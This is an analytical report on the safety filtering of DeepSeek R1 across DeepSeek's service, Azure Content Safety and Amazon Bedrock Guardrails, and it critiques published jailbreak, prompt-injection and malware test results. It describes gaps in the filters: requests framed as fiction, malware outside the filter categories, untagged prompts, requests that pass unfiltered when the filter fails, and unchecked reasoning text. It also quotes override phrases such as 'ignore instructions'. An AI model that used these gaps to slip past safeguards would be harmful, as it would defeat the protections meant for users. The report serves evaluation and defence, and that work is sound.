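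The filter made most of its mistakes on illegal behaviour, the category where it also helped most. Questions about drugs, gambling and violence use recognisable words, so they are easy to flag whether the answer is dangerous or sensible. "Harmful behaviour" includes invasion of privacy and psychological manipulation, which people can ask about in ordinary language. With the filter on, 13% of answers in this category were still unsafe, the highest share of any category.

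Without DeepSeek's filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the questions about illegal behaviour, a higher rate than for discrimination or ethics. DeepSeek's researchers write that R1 performs exceptionally well on illegal behaviour, but that is true only of the filtered service.

A filter of this kind blocks questions that a model could answer safely, as the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. Claude was about as safe as filtered R1 on the plain questions, with 10.7% unsafe answers against 8.5%, but it rejected only 3.6% of them. It therefore gave a safe and relevant answer 86% of the time, compared with 64% for filtered R1. Anthropic may run filters of its own, but a filter that only blocks cannot produce a helpful answer, so the model itself must have learned to give one.

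OpenAI's o1 was nearer to DeepSeek's approach. It had 9.0% unsafe answers and rejected half of the plain questions. Under jailbreaks it rejected 79.8%, against 87.3% for filtered R1. (DeepSeek's researchers give these two figures correctly in their table but swap them in the text, so the 87.3% belongs to R1 and not to o1.)

Few people will mind if the filter blocks a jailbreak, but a parent who asks how teenagers hide drug use loses a useful answer. DeepSeek's test questions were all risky by design, so they can't show how often the filter interrupts ordinary conversations. The public benchmark XSTest does measure excessive caution, but DeepSeek reports only one XSTest score for R1, not separate scores with and without the filter.

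The same is true of four other benchmarks. The researchers report that R1's average over six safety benchmarks is 85.9 without the filter and 95.0 with it. Both averages use the same scores for five of the six benchmarks, so the whole improvement comes from HarmBench.

### How far to trust the figures

DeepSeek tested its own filter with its own questions, and it had an interest in a good result. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's grades against human judgement and found agreement above 95%. That is accurate enough to establish a large fall, from 85.9% to 4.3%, but the 4.3% itself is uncertain. If the grader is wrong about a few answers in every hundred, the true figure could be 2% or 8%.

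The HarmBench results also depend on the researchers' decision to count a filter's automatic refusals as safe. This is reasonable if the user saw none of the answer. But the same rule would count some harmful answers as safe on DeepSeek's app, where an answer could appear on the screen before the service removed it.

The figures have been peer reviewed, since DeepSeek published the same results in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. However, reviewers do not normally repeat the experiments.

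Outsiders would also struggle to repeat this evaluation. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which grades the company on openness, gave it no points on publishing a risk evaluation when it released its model or on providing the code and prompts to reproduce one. DeepSeek was still collecting benchmark scores for its safety report in April 2025, more than two months after Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1.

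Stanford's graders also gave DeepSeek no points for measuring what safety training had achieved. DeepSeek compared the finished R1's performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge with that of a version from just before the last round of reinforcement learning, but it published no such comparison for safety. The effect of the wrapper is therefore much better documented than that of the safety training.

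The largest gap in these tests is that nobody attacked the filter. The jailbreak templates were written to fool language models, and the researchers did not adapt them when the filter blocked an attempt. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the *Nature* paper, calls the safety evaluation thorough but "all static testing", and points out that real attackers look for new ways in.

Ablove and colleagues got past DeepSeek's live filters with every question the website had blocked. This shows that a determined user could defeat both the keyword check and the check on the answer, but it does not give a failure rate for dangerous requests to R1, because the questions were political and the model was V3. DeepSeek's low figures are also hard to reconcile with the success rates of 98 to 100% that Struppek and colleagues achieved against V4-Pro through the company's official service in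 2026. DeepSeek's reference page for developers, *Chat Completions API*, lists a content filter among the reasons an answer may stop, but the company has not disclosed whether this is the system it tested with R1.

DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to add a similar filter. It published the full instruction for V3, which is also free to download. Another company could therefore copy the review and rewrite the standards for its own country and customers. It would have to compile its own keyword list, because DeepSeek did not publish one. It would also need enough computing power to run a second model as large as R1. It could use a smaller reviewer instead, but DeepSeek's accuracy figures do not cover one.

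## Azure: safety review and default content filter

When Microsoft began selling R1 in January 2025, it put the model behind Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service that also covers the other models it sells, rather than building a filter like DeepSeek's. The service checks both the prompt and the answer, mainly for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. When the security firm PointGuard AI tested R1 on Azure, its jailbreaks worked 37.6% of the time without the filter and 5.0% with it, but its requests for malware worked more than 90% of the time either way.

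Microsoft also reviewed R1 before listing it. It has described how it searched the model for malware, but it has published very little about how R1 answered harmful requests.

### What the review covered

In its launch post, Microsoft wrote that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The evaluations included security reviews and automated assessments of the model's behaviour. In February, Microsoft repeated the sentence in a post about its security products, without adding any results.

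A fuller account followed in a post that VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* dates to 4 March 2025. There, Microsoft lists four scans that it runs on its most prominent models:

- a search for malicious code hidden in the model
- a search for software vulnerabilities, both known and new
- a search for backdoors, such as code that runs by itself or contacts the network
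- a check of the model's layers for tampering or corruption

For R1, Microsoft went further. Teams of experts took the software apart and examined its source code, and red teams attacked it.

All four scans check whether R1's files could harm Azure or a customer's systems. A model can pass all four and still explain how to build a bomb, because the explanation is ordinary text that does no harm to those systems. The red teams may have tried to get such answers, but Microsoft does not describe what they tried or how often they succeeded.

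Malware scanning also cannot detect behaviour trained into a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files, which ordinary security tools can look for, from hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights, which leaves no malicious code to find. R1's readiness to answer harmful requests is not a backdoor, but it is also in the weights.

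Microsoft acknowledged this kind of limit in its March post. It told customers that no scan catches everything and that their trust in a model should depend above all on how far they trust its maker, which for R1 is DeepSeek. However, R1 on Azure runs on Microsoft's servers with no connection to DeepSeek, so customers' prompts do not go to China.

### What Microsoft published about the results

Microsoft's catalogue card for R1 is much less reassuring than the launch post. On the card, Microsoft writes that it and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models". It explains that R1 appears to have had less safety training. R1 is therefore more likely to produce harmful content, and it scores lower on safety and jailbreak tests.

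The card advises customers to use Azure's filter, run their own tests and consider hiding the reasoning text. It reproduces DeepSeek's results on about twenty benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general ability, but does not name the safety tests or give R1's scores on them. The field for safety evaluations contains only a note that the provider has not supplied the information.

The listed provider is DeepSeek, so the missing entry is formally DeepSeek's. But Microsoft had its own results. In a note on its evaluation tools, Microsoft states that it has evaluated the models sold directly by Azure, which include R1, against its Responsible AI standards. Customers could learn from the card that R1 was riskier than its competitors, but not by how much.

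In June 2025 Microsoft began to rank models by safety. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced a leaderboard based on the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, but gave no score for R1. The model card for R1-0528 lists a quality index of 0.87 and repeats the warning about alignment, but it also gives no safety score. Microsoft's published HarmBench figures for R1 come from its release of MAI-DS-R1, which it compared with R1.

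Microsoft says that for its leaderboard it sends the HarmBench requests as they are, without jailbreaks, and turns its content filter off. A leaderboard score would therefore have measured only the weights, not the filter. R1 does much better on plain requests than under attack, so even a good score would be weak evidence that it resists jailbreaks.

### Did Microsoft change the model?

At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different impression of how the company had made R1 safe. Senator Jacky Rosen asked him how to approach AI models from hostile countries. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Smith answered that Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app because of data going to China and content resembling Chinese propaganda. But he said that because the model was open, Microsoft had been able to analyse it and "change the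 code in the model" to "remove the harmful side effects".

Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App* reported Smith as saying that Microsoft had downloaded the model and changed its code. Smith said only that doing so "was possible for us". His wording is also technically imprecise, because changing R1's behaviour takes post-training, not an edit to a program. Microsoft declined to give TechCrunch any details, according to the newsletter Duo Discover.

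Smith was probably referring to MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft had released three weeks earlier. The catalogue card supports this reading, because in a version last updated in December 2025 Microsoft still warned customers that the original R1 was less aligned than other models. That warning would make little sense if Microsoft had already removed the harmful behaviour from the copy it was selling. Customers who chose the original R1 therefore got DeepSeek's weights, and any extra protection came from the filter.

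### How the filter decides

In its documentation, Microsoft describes four main classifiers, one each for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each classifier gives a text one of four severity levels, in the order safe < low < medium < high. The filter then compares the levels with the customer's thresholds:

block the text if its severity ≥ the threshold in at least one category

The default threshold is medium in all four categories, for both prompts and answers. If the filter blocks a prompt, the customer's software receives an error. If it blocks a finished answer, the software normally receives no text, only a notice that the answer was filtered.

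Azure's filter is simpler than DeepSeek's system, which uses a keyword list to select conversations for review. Azure's classifiers check every text, so they can catch a harmful question that contains no listed word. They miss one if they misjudge it or if its subject falls outside the four categories.

Microsoft's definitions for violence show what the levels mean in practice:

| Severity | Examples from the definition of violence | Default result |
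|---|---|---|
| Safe | Education, news and medicine; hunting; technical specifications of guns | Passes |
| Low | Violent scenes in fiction that do not glorify violence | Passes |
| Medium | Threats; requests or instructions for hurting a person, an animal or infrastructure | Blocked |
| High | Terrorist propaganda; plans for a bombing or shooting | Blocked |

The boundary between low and medium matters most, but the definitions leave it partly unclear. Historical references to genocide count as medium even if the writer does not endorse it, while general terms used in teaching history count as safe. A pupil's question about the Holocaust could fit either description. Microsoft does not say what share of harmless texts the filter blocks, so its effect on ordinary users is unknown.

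Microsoft trained and tested the four classifiers in eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and warns that quality may vary in others. It advertises support for more than 100 languages on the *Azure AI Content Safety* product page, but the filter may not be equally accurate in all of them. R1 can answer in many languages, so a request in Swahili, for example, might get past the filter more often than the same request in English.

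### Jailbreaks, planted instructions and copied text

Microsoft's Prompt Shields are two further classifiers that look for manipulation instead of harmful subjects. One checks the user's prompt for jailbreaks. It flags attempts to change the system's rules, give the model a new persona, insert a false conversation or obtain encoded answers. It classifies each prompt as an attack or not, without severity levels.

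The other classifier looks for instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, as in the agent hijackings that CAISI simulated. It works only if the developer marks which parts of the prompt come from documents. Microsoft's published table of default settings for text models includes the jailbreak check but not this one. An agent built on a model with those defaults therefore has no specific protection against hijacking unless its developer adds some.

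R1 may not have had even the jailbreak check by default in early 2025. Microsoft's page about serverless models, *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, lists only the four harm categories in the default filter. The table that includes the jailbreak check is on a page for Azure OpenAI, though Microsoft describes those settings as applying to all models except Whisper, which transcribes speech.

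The same table includes two checks for copied material in answers, one for known text such as song lyrics and articles, and one for code from public repositories. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, so the text check could noticeably improve R1's HarmBench result without making instructions for a weapon any harder to get.

All these checks depend on the filter being available. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the system is down or does not finish in time, the request goes ahead unfiltered. The response then contains an error message, but an application that does not check for it will show the unfiltered answer like any other. Microsoft could have made such requests fail instead, which would have been safer but would have interrupted customers' services.

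### Streamed answers and reasoning text

Because R1 reasons at length before it answers, developers often stream its output, showing the text as the model writes it. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service by default holds text back until the filter has checked it. It releases the output in segments and stops at the first one that exceeds a threshold. The user keeps the earlier segments, so part of a harmful answer can arrive before the filter detects the harm.

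Customers with permission to change filter policies can choose an asynchronous mode, which releases text immediately and checks it afterwards. The application then has to remove whatever the filter flags, as DeepSeek's own app did with answers about Tiananmen Square. Microsoft recommends the default mode when safety matters most, such as in a customer-facing chatbot in a regulated industry.

The documentation refers to "completions" and has no separate rules for reasoning text. R1's reasoning is part of the same output as its answer, so the filter presumably checks both. If R1 works through a violent request in its reasoning and then declines it, the filter may block the reasoning, and the user would then never see the refusal. In a streamed response, the reasoning comes first, so any harmful text in it that the filter misses reaches the user before the refusal.

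The catalogue card suggests hiding the reasoning, which the customer's application has to do. This is most useful for subjects that Azure's filter does not cover. In DeepSeek's HarmBench test, hiding the reasoning helped much less once DeepSeek's own filter was on. Azure's filter covers fewer subjects, so the benefit on Azure may be larger.

### Switching the filter off

Customers can set a separate threshold for each category, and different thresholds for prompts and answers. The loosest ordinary setting blocks only high-severity text. Microsoft explains in its configuration guide how to save these settings as a named filter and attach it to one or more deployments. A games company could allow medium-severity violence in a storytelling tool and keep the default filter for its help desk, while using the same model for both.

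A customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off completely for one of OpenAI's models. For a serverless model such as R1, the customer could disable the filter without approval, either when deploying the model or later with a switch on the deployment's details page.

So the filter was easier to remove from a model that Microsoft calls less aligned than from OpenAI's models, which have had more safety training. Microsoft does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that requiring approval would have achieved little, since anyone could download R1 and run it without a filter. That argument is weaker for the many firms that cannot run a model of R1's size themselves.

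A customer could also lose the filter by accident. On serverless deployments, it covers only requests sent through Microsoft's Model Inference API. If a developer calls the model through a different interface, nothing filters the traffic unless the developer adds Azure AI Content Safety separately. The newer version of the portal prevents one such accident by restoring Microsoft's default guardrail when a customer detaches a custom one from a model.

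### A violent request and a request for malware

If a user asks R1 on Azure how to stab a neighbour and avoid arrest, the violence classifier checks the prompt. A request for instructions on hurting a person fits the definition of medium severity, so the filter blocks the prompt whether or not R1 would have answered it.

If the user presents the request as a scene in a novel, the prompt may pass the input filter, because violence in fiction can be rated low severity. R1 might then write a scene that contains a workable plan. The output filter could still block the scene, since it contains instructions and not just a description. The request succeeds only if R1 complies and neither filter blocks the exchange.

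A user might ask for a program that encrypts every file on a computer and displays a ransom demand. This prompt contains no hate, sexual content or self-harm. The definition of violence mentions attacks on infrastructure, so a request to disable a hospital might count as violence, but a request that names no victim probably would not. The prompt also contains no jailbreak attempt to detect, because the user asks plainly and does not try to change any rules.

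R1 therefore receives the prompt and, judging by PointGuard's results, will usually comply. The answer is program code, and a violence classifier can hardly distinguish code that encrypts files for a ransom from code that encrypts them for a backup. The check for copied code compares the answer with public repositories, so newly written malware would pass. It might flag malware that R1 had copied from a public site, but only because it was copied. Microsoft's sample settings label copied code but do not block it.

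The malware gets through because it is outside the filter's scope, so more accurate classifiers for the same four categories would not help much. In its account of the leaderboards, Microsoft confirms that the default guardrails "don't target" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. The filter's definition of violence does include weapons, so it would probably block a question about poison gas that openly expressed an intent to kill. It might let through a question about one step in making the gas, because that could look like ordinary chemistry.

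Adding a jailbreak to the malware request could make it less likely to succeed, because the jailbreak check might flag the wording. A plain request has no jailbreak wording to flag, and R1 writes malicious code with little prompting.

The standards for DeepSeek's own filter cover hacking and fraud. A customer who moved from DeepSeek's service to Azure therefore gained a check on every text but lost coverage of some subjects. Microsoft lets customers define extra categories from a one-line description and a few samples, so a firm could try to add a category for malicious code. It is unknown how well such a category would work on R1's output.

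### PointGuard's test

PointGuard, then called AppSOC, tested Azure's R1 in March 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. It had tested a version of R1 outside Azure in February. The table shows both rounds, with the February figures from AppSOC's *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model*. Except in the last row, the figures are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Test | February, outside Azure | March, Azure, filter off | March, Azure, filter on |
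|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 91% | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Toxic language | 68% | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Leaks of training data | – | 32.7% | 10.0% |
| Prompt injection | 86% | 57.1% | 40% |
| Malware | 93% | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Virus code | – | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Unsafe software recommendations | 72% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Hallucinations | 81% | 50.4% | 0% |
| Overall risk score (out of 10) | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

The results mostly fit the filter's design. The rate of toxic language, which is close to the hate category, fell by almost three quarters, and the jailbreak rate fell by even more. The rates for malware and virus code, which are outside the default categories, hardly changed. The jailbreak tests must have asked mostly for something other than malicious code, or used wording that the filter recognised, because otherwise far more than 5% would have succeeded.

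PointGuard sells a prompt and answer monitoring service that competes with Azure's filter, and it uses these results to advertise that service. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about its verdict that R1 on Azure is unsuitable for business use with or without the filter. It casts less doubt on the large falls in jailbreaks and toxic language, because those results favor Azure's filter. The malware result helps PointGuard's marketing, but it also matches Microsoft's account of what the filter doesn't cover.

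### Problems with the figures

PointGuard does not give sample sizes for the Azure test. ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025) puts the February round at 6,400 tests, but the March round may have been smaller. If each percentage is a simple share of tests, 37.6% requires at least 85 tests and 5.0% requires at least 20. Even with samples that small (32 successes out of 85 and one out of 20), chance alone would produce a fall this large less than 1% of the time.

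Other rows may rest on very few tests. The malware figures could be 29 out of 30 without the filter and 15 out of 16 with it, in which case R1 failed to produce malware once in each run. The prompt injection figures could be 20 and 14 out of 35, and chance could easily explain that difference.

PointGuard also contradicts itself about prompt injection, its term for attacks that override a system's instructions or make it leak data. Its blog post says the failure rate falls from 57.1% to 40% with the filter. *PointGuard Labs Report*, PointGuard AI's summary comparing R1 with the Chinese model Qwen-2.5, uses the same two numbers as evidence that the filter made the results worse. The blog's version is more plausible, since a filter that only blocks text should not help an attacker, but the contradiction makes this figure weak evidence.

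The fall in hallucinations from 50.4% to zero is harder to accept. A false statement about a chemical element or a court case contains no hate or violence for the filter to catch. Azure's "groundedness" check compares an answer with documents the customer supplies, but the table of defaults does not include it. Perhaps the filter or a technical fault stopped these requests, and PointGuard counted every missing answer as a pass.

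The software recommendation test casts further doubt on the zero. Information Security Buzz says that in this test R1 invented packages as well as suggesting unsafe ones. The failure rate was 6.9% with the filter on, up from 5.8% without it, so R1 was still making things up. PointGuard suggests that the filter may have caused the small rise by interfering with the model, but random variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

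A more basic problem is that the results without any filter changed sharply between February and March. The jailbreak failure rate fell from 91% to 37.6%, and the rate for toxic language fell from 68% to 14.8%. In the summary of its Azure test, PointGuard AI describes the results as similar to those from versions downloaded from DeepSeek, but that is true of malware and not of most other categories.

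The February test may have used different weights, since AppSOC refers only to "a version" of R1 and warns that results could vary by version and platform. It may also have used harder prompts, or some protection may have remained active on Azure when PointGuard believed the filter was off. The filter blocked most of the jailbreaks in the March round, but the results do not show how it would handle the ones that had worked 91% of the time, or an attacker who rewrites a prompt each time it is blocked.

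The overall risk score is the least informative number in the table. AppSOC calculated the February score from four parts, only one of which measured security. The others covered compliance, operations and adoption, and included factors such as the number of downloads and the publisher's location, which a content filter cannot change. If PointGuard scored the Azure version the same way, the drop from 8.4 to 8.3 understates the filter's effect on jailbreaks and toxic language.

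Nobody else appears to have published a test of Azure's R1 with the filter on and off. Microsoft is best placed to run one, but its leaderboards do not compare the two settings for any model. It runs HarmBench only with the filter off and a test of dangerous knowledge only with the filter on.

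## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and the practice of other hosts

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails can cover subjects that Azure's default filter misses, but customers who use R1 on Bedrock must create a guardrail and name it in each request. *Building Robust LLM Guardrails for DeepSeek-R1 in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), a blog post by the security firm Protect AI, reports that a guardrail blocked 90 of 105 serious attacks on R1, but the firm had based its rules on attacks from the same set. Google, Nvidia and IBM also left filtering of DeepSeek's models to their customers.

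### What R1 on Bedrock comes with

When Amazon launched the serverless version of R1 in March 2025, AWS "strongly" recommended using a guardrail. But the two code samples in the launch post call R1 without one, as do the two on Amazon's later model card, *DeepSeek-R1*, so developers who copy them get no guardrail. The product page, *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock*, still only recommends guardrails.

The model card lists R1's maximum answer length and the regions where it is available, but no safety tests. Customers can run their own with Amazon's evaluation tools, which measure toxicity and robustness among other things.

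Raina, Zhang and colleagues, employees of Amazon and Protect AI, write in their joint post *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock* that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in R1, including jailbreaks. They urge companies to assess the model's security before adopting it.

Customers' needs differ, since a bank might want to block investment advice that a financial newspaper needs, and every check costs money. These are better reasons for letting customers change a default, as Azure did, than for having no default. Beginners working from sample code are the most likely to forget a guardrail and the least likely to know how R1 behaves under attack. AWS did not say in its March announcement how many of its R1 customers used a guardrail.

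### How a guardrail handles a request

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when a request names a guardrail:

prompt → all rules at once → R1 → answer → all rules at once → user

If a rule blocks the prompt or the answer, the user instead gets a message the customer wrote in advance. The customer pays for the checks in both cases, but pays for running R1 only if the prompt passes. Because R1's reasoning is often long, blocking an attack at the prompt also saves money.

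Amazon updates the classifiers behind the rules from time to time, and the updates apply automatically. A guardrail can therefore become better or worse at stopping a particular attack without any change by the customer. AWS advises customers to keep testing. Published test results may also be out of date, since they apply to the classifiers in use at the time of the test.

### Content filters and their strengths

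The main part of a guardrail is a set of six content filters. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists them as hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Each classifier reports how confident it is that a text belongs to its category: none, low, medium or high. The customer then chooses a strength for each filter, as AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains:

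| Filter strength | Confidence at which the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Low | High |
| Medium | Medium or high |
| High | Low, medium or high |

These levels are based on the classifier's confidence that a text is harmful, whereas Azure's similar-looking levels are based on the text's severity. A playground taunt is mild but unmistakably an insult, so Amazon's filter could block it even at low strength. A plan for a mass poisoning worded like a cooking lesson is extremely severe, but the classifier may have only low confidence that it is harmful. Only the high setting would then block it, along with every harmless text given the same low-confidence rating.

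The misconduct filter is the most important protection that Bedrock Guardrails offers beyond Azure's defaults. The ransomware request that Azure's four categories miss would probably count as misconduct. AWS does not publish how often the filter catches such requests.

If the prompt gets through, the answer is harder to judge. In the service's "Standard" tier, the filters also look for harmful content in a program's comments, variable names and text strings. They could detect a ransom note inside the code but might miss a file-encrypting program whose labels are all neutral.

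### Topics, words, personal data and grounding

Customers can block other subjects by setting up denied topics. They give each topic a name, a definition and some sample phrases, and a classifier checks prompts and answers for it. AWS's example is a music service that refuses to discuss heavy metal. A university could make the production of nerve agents a denied topic in the same way, although the protection would depend on how accurately the classifier applied the definition.

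Word filters are simpler and block only exact matches, so a rule against "cocaine" will not stop "c0c@ine" unless the customer lists that spelling too. Amazon also supplies a ready-made list of profanity.

The rules for personal data detect items such as names, addresses and social security numbers, and either block the text or mask the item, as in "My name is {NAME}". They protect privacy but do little to stop R1 explaining something dangerous, though customers can add their own search patterns, including ones for typical jailbreak phrases. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the diagnostic record of a masked answer contains the original values, so a company that logs the record also stores the data it meant to hide.

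Grounding checks deal with accuracy. They score an answer on how well it agrees with a source document and how relevant it is to the question:

block the answer if either score < the customer's threshold

With a threshold of 0.85, an answer that scores 0.80 for agreement with its source is blocked. Dangerous instructions that R1 had copied faithfully from the source would pass this check. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks also test accuracy, by comparing an answer with a set of logical rules.

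### Jailbreaks and the need to mark the user's text

The prompt-attack filter looks for jailbreaks and attempts to override the developer's instructions. In the Standard tier, it also looks for attempts to make the model reveal those instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains why this is difficult. A developer may begin a prompt by telling the model that it is a banking assistant, and an attacker may tell it that it is a chemistry expert and ask how to make sulfuric acid. Both assign the model a role, so a classifier that sees them together cannot easily tell whose instructions are legitimate.

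Amazon's solution is to have developers tag the user's part of the prompt. The tags are required with InvokeModel, one of the two interfaces applications can use to call R1. Without them, the filter does not check for prompt attacks. A developer who omits the tags therefore gets no jailbreak check, even with the prompt-attack filter set to high and the guardrail named in every request.

Converse, the other interface, keeps the developer's instructions and the user's messages in separate fields, so tags are optional. But if a developer marks any text for checking, most of the rules skip the unmarked text. Suppose an agent asks R1 to summarise an email and marks only the user's request. The guardrail would not check for attacks in the email, which is where an attacker would plant instructions to hijack the agent.

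A related gap affects agents that fetch material with tools. On Converse, a guardrail does not check the results a tool returns or the arguments the model passes to it. The guardrail could therefore miss both an instruction planted in a tool's results and the harmful action that follows. AWS's published request format for R1 has no field for tools, so an agent built on R1 would probably receive tool results as ordinary prompt text, which the guardrail can check. The gap is more serious for models with built-in tool support.

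### Attaching a guardrail or calling it separately

The first customers to run the full R1 on Bedrock could not attach a guardrail to a model call. BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS* (2025), a reprint of Amazon's January announcement, states that R1 from the Bedrock Marketplace "can only be used with" a function called ApplyGuardrail. A guardrail was optional, but this function was the only way to use one. An answer on AWS's question site, *Bedrock Guardrails with DeepSeek*, gives the same restriction for the Marketplace and for SageMaker JumpStart, another Amazon service for deploying models.

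ApplyGuardrail checks a piece of text without calling any model. As AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) shows, the customer's application has to connect the steps itself:

1. Send the user's prompt to ApplyGuardrail, labeled as input.
2. If the guardrail does not intervene, send the prompt to R1.
3. Send R1's answer to ApplyGuardrail, labeled as output.
4. Show the answer, or the stock message if the guardrail intervened.

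With an attached guardrail, Bedrock checks the prompt, runs the model and checks the response in a single request. With ApplyGuardrail, the programmer has to code these steps separately, and leaving out the last one means the model's answers are never checked. The omission would probably go unnoticed until someone found a prompt that got past the input check.

A large advantage of the separate call is that it works with any model on any computer. A company that runs the downloaded R1 on its own servers can use Amazon's filter by sending the text to Amazon for checking. The company would still have to set up the checks and pay for them.

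Amazon later removed the restriction. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Protect your DeepSeek model deployments with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a reprint of an AWS guide, describes attaching a guardrail directly to Marketplace models and to the distilled models that customers import. The serverless R1 also accepts a guardrail in the request. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer function that runs checks without a guardrail and returns only scores, so customers must decide what to block and build that into their own software.

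### Does the guardrail read R1's reasoning?

Guardrails does not cover R1's reasoning when the model is called through the Converse API. According to AWS's overview of Guardrails, the safeguards apply to prompts and responses "excluding reasoning content blocks", and Converse returns R1's reasoning in such a block, separate from the answer.

InvokeModel works differently. According to AWS's *DeepSeek models*, it returns R1's output as plain text without a reasoning block. If the reasoning is part of that text, the guardrail presumably checks it like any other part of the answer, though AWS does not confirm this. The choice of interface thus affects two protections:

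| Way of using the guardrail | Jailbreak check on the prompt | Check on the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Attached, Converse | Yes, if the filter is on | No |
| Attached, InvokeModel | Only on tagged text | Probably |
| ApplyGuardrail | On whatever the application sends | If the application sends it |

DeepSeek's HarmBench test included many cases in which only R1's reasoning was harmful. In these cases, a guardrail on Converse would check only the harmless answer and let the whole response through. Its input filters would probably have blocked many of the prompts first, but if a prompt got past them, the guardrail would not check the reasoning.

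Amazon does not explain why its guardrails exclude the reasoning. One possible reason is that a filter that read the reasoning would block some good refusals. That would justify the exclusion only if users never see the reasoning. Converse returns the reasoning in a separate block that an application can ignore, and the sample program in Amazon's launch post prints only the answer. But the sample in the documentation for DeepSeek's models prints the reasoning as well.

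### Protect AI's attacks on R1

Protect AI's exercise is a rare public test of R1 on Bedrock with a guardrail. The firm, which Palo Alto Networks has since bought, used its attack tool Recon on the serverless R1. Recon sends known attacks from a library that the firm's researchers update every week. Without a guardrail, 560 attacks succeeded:

| Category | What the attacker does | Successes |
|---|---|---|
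| Jailbreak | Tries to get around the model's restrictions | 224 |
| Prompt injection | Inserts instructions that override the normal ones | 157 |
| Evasion | Disguises harmful content, for example with odd spellings | 96 |
| Safety | Not defined, presumably plain harmful requests | 64 |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds random-looking text to confuse the model | 13 |
| System prompt leak | Gets the model to reveal its instructions | 6 |

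Protect AI rated 105 of the successful attacks critical, 297 high, 106 medium and 52 low. It does not report how many attacks failed, so these counts do not give an attack success rate (ASR). If Recon sent 600 attacks, R1 did very badly, but if it sent 6,000, R1 did better than in most other tests.

Next, the firm gave examples of the critical attacks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and asked it how they worked and how to stop them. It turned the recommendations into a guardrail with five parts:

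- denied topics such as jailbreak attempts, with sample phrases derived from the attacks
- content filters, set to high
- a list of forbidden phrases, including "ignore instructions" and "developer mode"
- personal-data rules, with added search patterns for typical attacks
- grounding checks with a threshold of 0.85

The firm then replayed the 105 critical attacks, and the guardrail blocked 90 of them (85.7%). It stopped all 13 adversarial suffixes, 42 of 48 prompt injections, and 35 of the 44 attacks in other categories.

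This replay seems to have tested the guardrail without R1. The code passes only the prompts and the guardrail's identifier, and the run took 75 seconds, or about 0.7 seconds per prompt, which is far too fast for a model that reasons at length. The 85.7% is therefore the share of attacks that the guardrail stopped at the input. R1 might have refused some of the other 15 on a second try, and the output check might have caught some of the answers, so in this respect the figure could be too low.

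### Why the result still flatters the guardrail

Protect AI tested its rules on the same attacks it had derived them from, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the rules would work against new attacks.

If several attacks in the library contain "ignore instructions", making that a forbidden phrase will stop all of them on replay, but a new attacker who writes "forget what they told you earlier" will avoid the rule without knowing it exists. The content filters and denied topics should work better on new wording because they use classifiers, but the firm does not report which part of the guardrail stopped which attack.

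The overlap was only partial, because the code limits the examples for Claude to five per category. With six categories, Claude saw at most 30 of the 105 attacks. Even if the guardrail blocked all 30, it also blocked 60 of the other 75 (80%), which is some evidence that the rules work beyond the examples. But all 105 attacks came from one library, in which many probably share a template, and the firm's staff could have looked at all of them.

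Protect AI could have run a better test by replaying the other 455 attacks that had succeeded against R1 but were not critical. This would have shown how the rules handled attacks they were not based on. It would be better still to withhold whole kinds of attack while writing the rules, or to wait for new ones to enter the library. The best test would use an attacker who rewrites each blocked prompt and tries again, as Cisco's search program did when R1 refused.

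Later in the same post, the firm claims that its guardrail blocked "100% of tested critical threats", but it does not explain how this fits with the 15 attacks that got through. The higher number may come from a second Recon scan, of R1 with the guardrail attached, in which R1's own refusals and the output check would also have counted. The firm reports only one result for that scan, which is that the overall risk fell from medium to low. The 85.7% figure is the better one to use because it comes with counts.

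The firm also had a commercial interest in a good result, because it is an Amazon partner and uses the post to promote two of its security products, Recon and Layer.

### Harmless requests that the rules would block

Protect AI admits that its guardrail blocked a few legitimate requests but does not say how many. The replay could not have measured wrongly blocked requests because every prompt in it was an attack, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

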